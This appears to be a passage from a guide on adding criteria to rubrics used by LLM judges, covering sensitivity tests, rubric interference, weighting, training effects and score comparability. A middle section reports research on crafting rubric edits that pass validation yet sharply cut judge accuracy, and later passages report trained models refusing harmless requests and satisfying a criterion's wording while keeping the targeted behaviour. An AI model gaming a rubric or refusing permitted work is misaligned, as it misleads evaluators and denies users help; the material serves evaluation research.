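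The total score is a poor way to tell whether a judge has caught a small fault. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu altered answers from HealthBench and WildBench, another benchmark of open-ended requests, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences or adding irrelevant material. Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, but irrelevant additions often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter. By comparison, one presumptuous sentence makes up about 5% of answer B.

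The developer should therefore look at the new criterion's own verdict. It should change if they insert "You must be feeling completely overwhelmed" into answer C, but not if they reword the condolence as "I'm sorry for your loss". *Judge Reliability Harness* presents an open-source tool that generates both kinds of test, using edits that change an answer's meaning and edits that preserve it.

### Changes to other verdicts

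If the judge reads the whole rubric in one call, a new criterion can change its verdicts on the old ones. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared models' verdicts on HealthBench criteria judged one at a time with their verdicts on up to ten at once. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task, so chance does not explain the changes. Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids this problem, because the judge never sees the new criterion when it rules on the draft letter.

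The risk is greater when the judge uses the rubric to make one overall choice. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026; shorter account titled *When Rubrics Backfire*) shows that an edited rubric can pass validation and still make a judge much less accurate on other kinds of request. The judge, Qwen3-14B, chose the better of two answers, and its accuracy was measured by how often it agreed with reference labels, which mostly record people's preferences. Each experiment used a benchmark to represent the requests on which a developer validates a rubric, and a target set to represent those on which they later use it.

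The researchers searched for harmful edits. They had another LLM rewrite the rubric to correct the judge's mistakes, without telling it that some of the "mistakes" were correct choices from the target set. From the rubrics that did at least as well as the original on a validation sample of the benchmark, they picked the one that did worst on the target. For comparison, they also ran the search using only the benchmark, as a developer trying to improve a rubric might. These are the judge's accuracies on the target sets.

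| Target set | Original rubric | Edited for the benchmark only | Edited to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world requests | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The largest drop in accuracy was 27.9 percentage points, which left the judge only slightly better than chance, even though its accuracy on the matching benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%. Reading the rubrics would not have revealed the problem either, because human and LLM reviewers tended to prefer the harmful versions in blind comparisons.

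Validation can miss harm as large as the 27.9-point drop, but an ordinary edit is unlikely to do this much damage. Editing for the benchmark alone changed accuracy on the target sets by between −4.7 and +2.4 points.

The harmful edits look reasonable. One added an instruction to favour answers that get straight to the point and to penalise unrequested context. The judge then changed its choice on a request about what a startup founder might say at a party. It had chosen the answer people preferred, which offered several natural phrasings, but after the edit it chose one with a single pitch.

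The criterion "Does not tell the user how they feel" could cause similar trouble outside the bank. If a user says their manager shouts at them every day and asks whether they are overreacting, "That sounds exhausting" might be just what they need to hear, but the criterion could penalize it. A developer who has tested the criterion only on requests from bereaved customers does not know how it will work on requests like this one.

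Ding and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the judge correctly decided examples, taking a majority vote of three judge models, and requiring the edited rubric to pass a second benchmark. The second benchmark helped most in three of the four settings and cut the loss on real-world requests from 9.5 points to 4.3, but it did not reduce the 27.9-point drop.

### Counting one fault twice

Suppose the developer also adds "does not patronise the reader", worth 2 points, and "is tactful", worth 1. The rubric now has 17 points, and answer B can lose 5 of them for the sentence about feeling overwhelmed, which would give it 12/17, or 0.71. A tactful answer that gives the wrong steps loses 3 points and scores 0.82. With the first new criterion alone, answer B would have scored 0.86 and the answer with the wrong steps 0.79.

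*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both overlap and misplaced weight. An answer about longer hours explained the benefits and drawbacks but lost to a less informative answer whose single recommendation satisfied three overlapping criteria. An answer with the wrong capital of France beat the correct one because it had a heading and a friendly closing. The paper's remedy is to have an LLM compare the criteria two at a time, decide which matters more for the request, and calculate weights from the results. That should lower an answer's score more for wrong steps than for a tactless sentence. But if the LLM considers three overlapping criteria equally important, they can still receive three shares of the weight.

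*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends removing redundant criteria and giving less weight to those whose verdicts are highly correlated. But two criteria can be correlated without overlapping. For example, a criterion that penalises slogans and one that penalises presumed feelings may fail the same answers because one model produces both faults. To check for overlap, the developer can delete the sentence about feelings and judge the answer again. If both verdicts change, both criteria were penalising that sentence.

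### Training on the new criterion

False alarms that follow a pattern do more harm in training because the model learns from them. Here are the four answers from the earlier training example, scored on the 14-point rubric by two judges. One applies the new criterion correctly, and the other mistakes every expression of sympathy for a claim about the user's feelings.

| Answer | Points, correct judge | Advantage | Points, mistaken judge | Advantage |
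|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (kind, badly laid out) | 13 | 0 | 11 | −1.41 |
| B (patronising) | 12 | −1.41 | 12 | 0 |
| C (tactful) | 14 | +1.41 | 12 | 0 |
| D (no sympathy) | 13 | 0 | 13 | +1.41 |

With the correct judge, training pushes the model towards C and away from B. With the mistaken judge, it pushes the model towards D, which doesn't mention the death with any sympathy. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over many answers, but this mistake would not.

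Ding and colleagues found that trained models overcorrected. A model trained on choices made with the rubric that favoured directness gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have been better. A harmlessness rubric that treated not engaging as the safest option led to refusals of harmless requests. On the target requests, an independent LLM judge preferred models trained with the harmful rubrics to models trained with the original rubrics in only about 40% of comparisons.

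A model can also satisfy a criterion's wording but keep the behavior it was meant to stop, much as GPT-5.3 Instant dropped the phrase "you're not broken" but kept consoling people. For example, "Many people feel overwhelmed at a time like this" doesn't state what this user feels, so it might earn both points. A broader criterion would catch that sentence but would also wrongly flag more sentences that are acceptable.

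### Comparing old and new scores

Adding the criterion raises answer A's score from 11/12 to 13/14, although the answer has not changed. A developer who compares last month's average score with this month's could mistake the difference for progress.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much scores can change when only the rubric's structure changes. Some criteria in HealthBench Professional give full points if an answer does at least one of several things. They split each of these criteria into separate items worth equal shares of the points, then had the same judge score the same answers again. If a 3-point criterion asks for at least one of three documents, an answer that names only one gets 3 points before the split and 1 point after it.

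In the conversations with such criteria, scores fell by 8.4 points out of 100 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge and by 15.9 with GPT-5.4. Splitting criteria that required several things at once raised scores, because answers could then earn partial credit. When the researchers made both changes, six models' scores on the whole benchmark fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

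A ranking may therefore stay the same even if a change in the rubric's structure makes the scores incomparable. This is less reassuring when the new criterion is about tone, because the developer adds it to make tactful models rank higher.

Changing the judge model can shift scores just as changing the rubric can. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to investigate before it could confirm that the answers had not become worse.

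### A procedure for adding a criterion

None of these studies tested the following steps as a whole. Some steps have experimental support, and others are sensible practice.

1. Write a definition with one or two examples and near misses, and have two people label the same answers with it. Sharma and colleagues' work on research reports gives some support for short examples, and the copy-editors' disagreement over "tone" shows why the developer should measure people's agreement.

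2. Test the judge on labelled answers that include obvious faults, mild faults, near misses and ordinary sound answers. Add pairs that differ by one sentence, and try the reversed criterion. MagicSchool's experience supports keeping a set of severe cases, and Bagaria and colleagues' results support the paired tests, at least for weak judges. The mild cases are sensible practice, since MagicSchool left them out.

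3. Keep some labelled answers out of sight until the wording is final. They should come from different requests and, if possible, different models, so that the judge cannot succeed by recognising a few familiar phrases. Include every kind of request on which the criterion will be used. Ding and colleagues' experiments are good evidence for this, though they also show that passing two benchmarks does not guarantee good results on a third set of requests.

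4. Score a sample with and without the new criterion and check that the other verdicts stay the same. The evidence for this step is strong when a judge reads the whole rubric at once. With separate calls, the old verdicts can change only by chance, and the developer needs to check only for overlap.

5. Run the criterion on current outputs for a while with a weight of zero, and read its flags. The false-alarm arithmetic explains why this is worthwhile, but no study here compares developers who did it with developers who did not.

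6. Give the rubric and judge a new version number, then rescore stored outputs before comparing models or months. Dixit and Hosseini's results support this directly. If the judge uses separate calls and has not changed, the developer can reuse the old verdicts and needs only one new call per stored answer.

7. After training on the criterion, have people read new answers, especially those with full marks. Models' habit of exploiting rubrics is well documented, but how many answers people should read is a matter of judgement.

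8. Decide in advance when to retire the criterion. For example, the developer could remove it from the score once the judge has found no real case in 3,000 answers from each of two successive models, which would suggest a rate of detectable faults below about 0.1%. The threshold is a choice, not a research finding. The developer should keep the test cases and run them on every new judge, and run the criterion itself on every new model, in case the habit returns.
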